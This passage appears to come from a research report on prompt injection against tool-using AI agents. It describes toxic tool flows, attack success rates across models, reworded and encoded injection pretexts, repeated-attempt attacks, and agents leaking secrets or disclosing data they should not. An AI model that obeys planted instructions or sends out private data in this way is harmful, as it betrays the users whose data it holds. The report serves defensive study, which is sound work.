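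A language model labelled each tool according to whether it could bring in outside content, reach private data or send data out. It was given all of a server's tools together, with each tool's description and the inputs it accepts. Three reviewers then checked the labels and settled disagreements by majority vote. Measured against their decisions, the model had a precision of 85.5%, so about one in seven of its labels was wrong. Its recall was 98.0%, so it missed 2% of the labels it should have given. However, the reviewers worked largely from the model's own summaries and reasoning, so they may have overlooked some of its mistakes.

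This stage produced 5,666 suspected tools, 46% of the total. The researchers tested these in the code editor Cursor, using a script that typed requests naming each tool. Where they could, they planted marked text for the tool to fetch, or fake secrets for it to read or send. The tests confirmed 1,062 tools, 8.7% of the total.

Many of the other 4,604 may still be dangerous. About 30% of the servers needed outside-service accounts that the researchers could not easily open. Others depended on databases or desktop programs, and several did not run reliably. So 1,062 is closer to a minimum than a best estimate.

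Of the confirmed tools, 487 bring in outside content, 406 reach private data and 190 can send data out. A few do more than one of these, and two do all three. What the tools do mostly matches what their servers are for. About 28% of social media servers had a tool that brings in outside content, 29% of development and testing servers had one that reads private data, and 37% of communication and email servers had one that sends data out. Some labels look doubtful. The researchers list nine of the eleven tools on a server for the discussion site Hacker News as able to send data out, and none as bringing in outside content.

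Although 370 servers (27.2%) had at least one confirmed tool, only two covered all three roles, so most of the danger comes from combining servers. GitHub's server is unusual by this measure because it supplied all three roles in the Invariant Labs demonstration.

Based on a rough calculation from these counts, a user who installed five of these servers at random would have about a 5% chance of getting all three roles, and a user who installed ten would have about a 21% chance. The real rates are probably higher, because people choose servers for their usefulness and some applications can already read files or run commands without any server. Zhao and colleagues surveyed public listings, not users' computers, so they could not measure how many working agents contain a toxic flow. They also did not count destructive tools.

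### Ten chains and a hundred trials

To test whether attacks would work, the researchers built ten chains, each with one tool per role. They made nine by randomly combining popular tools from different servers. The tenth used three email tools from a single Microsoft 365 server. They planted instructions where the first tool would read them, then gave Cursor an ordinary request, such as fetching a web page. Cursor used its default model setting and approved every tool call automatically. A trial succeeded if private data reached the intended receiver.

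Nine of the ten chains leaked data at least once, but only 36 of the 100 trials succeeded. The first figure is much higher because a chain counted if just one of its ten trials succeeded. An attack that works 20% of the time has a 1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89% chance of working at least once in ten tries. The nine chains show that most of these combinations can be exploited, while the 36% is a better guide to how often one planted instruction works against one agent. However, an attacker who plants the same text where many agents will read it needs only one of them to follow it.

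The most vulnerable chain, which fetched a web page, read a local file and sent an email, leaked data in eight trials. The only chain that never leaked combined a web scraper, a tool for reading a work-planning board and a tool for creating folders in a record collection on the music site Discogs. Zhao and colleagues concluded that attacks fail more often when the tools are barely related, because it is hard to make the model call them naturally. This is plausible because planted instructions work best when they look like part of the task. But ten chains is a small sample, and the Microsoft 365 chain leaked in only three trials even though all its tools handled email.

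The tests also favored the attacker in some ways. Several chains sent data out through Slack or the project tracker Linear, which normally post to a company's own workspace, so a real attacker would need access to that workspace. Automatic approval also removed the user's chance to intervene, though that setting is fairly common. Zhao and colleagues cite Anthropic usage statistics in which about 20% of new users and over 40% of experienced ones let the agent act with full automatic approval.

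### Differences between models

The researchers then tested the most vulnerable chain with different models in five applications. They used three versions of the planted instructions: one blunt, one polite and one encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. They ran each combination five times, but did not test DeepSeek-R1 in Cursor.

| Model | Trials that leaked data | Share |
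|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0 of 75 | 0% |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 75 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 11 of 75 | 15% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12 of 75 | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53 of 75 | 71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45 of 60 | 75% |

All six models had the same tools, and therefore the same toxic flow, but the risk of a leak ranged from very low to very high. The application usually mattered less than the model, but nine of GPT-4.1's twelve leaks happened in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

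These results complicate Invariant Labs' argument that "Model Alignment Is Not Enough". Its evidence was that the GitHub attack succeeded against Claude 4 Opus, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, both released later in 2025, resisted everything Zhao and colleagues tried. Invariant Labs also argued that security depends on context and that general training cannot anticipate what each organization wants to protect, which a perfect score on one chain does not refute.

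The perfect scores also came from three fixed versions of one attack. A real attacker who fails can rewrite the text and try again. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* makes the general point that weak attacks reveal little about how susceptible a system is.

### Attackers who adapt

Anthropic tested the same Sonnet model in its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, against a program that tries and combines many injection techniques known to work. The attacks succeeded 13.8% of the time against the model alone and 1.9% of the time with Anthropic's improved safeguards. Zhao and colleagues did not test in a browser, so the stronger attacker may not explain the whole difference between their results and Anthropic's.

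*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which human attackers succeeded against every model. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, including members of the Claude 4.5 and GPT-5 families. To succeed, an attacker had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and usually also keep it from mentioning the action in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes accumulated at a roughly constant rate, with no sign that the participants were running out of ideas.

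Participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Real attackers rarely know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents were, not as an estimate of how often attacks succeed in practice.

Repeated attempts can make an attack with a low success rate dangerous. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, the security firm that also ran the competition. A single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Opus 4.5. The success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed about 99% of the time. The measured rate of 63% suggests that Opus 4.5 was much harder to break in some scenarios than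 in others.

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) studied why an attack's wording matters. They gave an agent a fake secret token, told it to keep the token confidential and asked it to summarize an attacker-written web page. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, resisted ten kinds of plainly worded attack. When the page instead presented the token as an "integrity signature" that the agent had to attach to its summary, GPT-4o leaked it in all twenty trials.

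Five paraphrases of that attack had success rates ranging from 0% to 100%, so a test with only one wording could have made the model look completely safe or completely vulnerable. An attacker who tried three of the paraphrases at random would have had about a 96% chance of finding one that worked.

The reworded attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time with the confidentiality instruction and 38.1% of the time without it. Rahman and Kim concluded from this small difference that the model was processing the planted text as part of its task rather than overriding the instruction.

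The study is limited because it tested older or small models and each agent made only one decision. Thirteen pretexts that the researchers wrote from scratch all failed, so the attacker needs a template that already works. ChatGPT itself leaked nothing in 48 trials, but the researchers could not tell what protected it and tested only whether it would reveal the token in its reply.

Their comparison of defences supports Invariant Labs' preference for limits outside the model. SecAlign, a method that trains a model to ignore injected instructions, let through 32.5% of the reworded attacks on a small Llama model. No reworded attack succeeded when the agent could send data only to approved addresses, or when the part of the agent that read the page never had the token. An approved list works by definition because it blocks everything sent to other addresses, including legitimate messages.

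### Results from 2026 models

AI companies publish prompt injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. The results depend heavily on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reported that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model controlled a graphical interface and used extended reasoning, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance that at least one of 200 attempts would succeed was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

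Safeguards made a larger difference for Claude Opus 4.8, released in May. VentureBeat later reported that attacks on the model in browser tests succeeded on 31.5% of attempts without safeguards and 0.5% with them. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, the rate fell to zero across 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. In a broader Gray Swan test that allowed fifteen attempts, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against Opus 4.8. According to the same article, OpenAI admitted the previous December that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

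OpenAI has made similar progress. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of indirect injections in internal tests, up from 96.23%, which means the failure rate fell about eighteenfold. OpenAI trained and tested the model against the same automated attacker, GPT-Red, so the model may do worse against an unfamiliar one.

On a Gray Swan benchmark, attackers with fifteen attempts succeeded 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% against its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan selected the 1,810 attacks from competitions held months before GPT-6 Astra's release. The benchmark therefore measures how well the model resists proven attacks that nobody had adapted to it.

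The published comparison for Google's models is older. Google DeepMind (2025) trained Gemini 2.5 on injections that an automated attacker had generated to extract sensitive information, and the training helped. SecurityWeek reported that in an email scenario, an attack that keeps refining its text succeeded 53.6% of the time against Gemini 2.5, down from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0.

Training has thus weakened the empirical part of Invariant Labs' argument, but the part about context has held up better. Some of the best evidence for it comes from tests of carelessness, not injection. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions. The model disclosed data it should not have in 4.3% of the relevant tests. When OpenAI gave it a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rate barely changed, at 4.5%. The same policy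 reduced the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 14.1% to 8.8%. To avoid such mistakes, a model has to know who is allowed to see what, which differs between workplaces.

### Disclosures in real products

Researchers have continued to find attacks of this kind in widely used products. Invariant Labs' post mentioned a similar flaw that Legit Security had reported in GitLab Duo, GitLab's AI assistant. *The Trifecta*, by the security company Tenable, describes three flaws in Google's Gemini assistants, which Google has since fixed. One let an attacker use Gemini's browsing tool, a legitimate part of the product, to send out a user's saved information and location.

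These cases came from researchers, so they show that toxic flows exist in real products but not how often criminals exploit them. Press reports also group them with attacks that work differently. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, covers four pieces of research from July 2026 as examples of a single flaw. In one, Manifold Security found that another browser extension could fake a user's click and make Claude for Chrome read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. This happened silently if the user had turned on "Act without asking" mode. The attack needs a hostile extension on the user's computer, so it is not a toxic flow.
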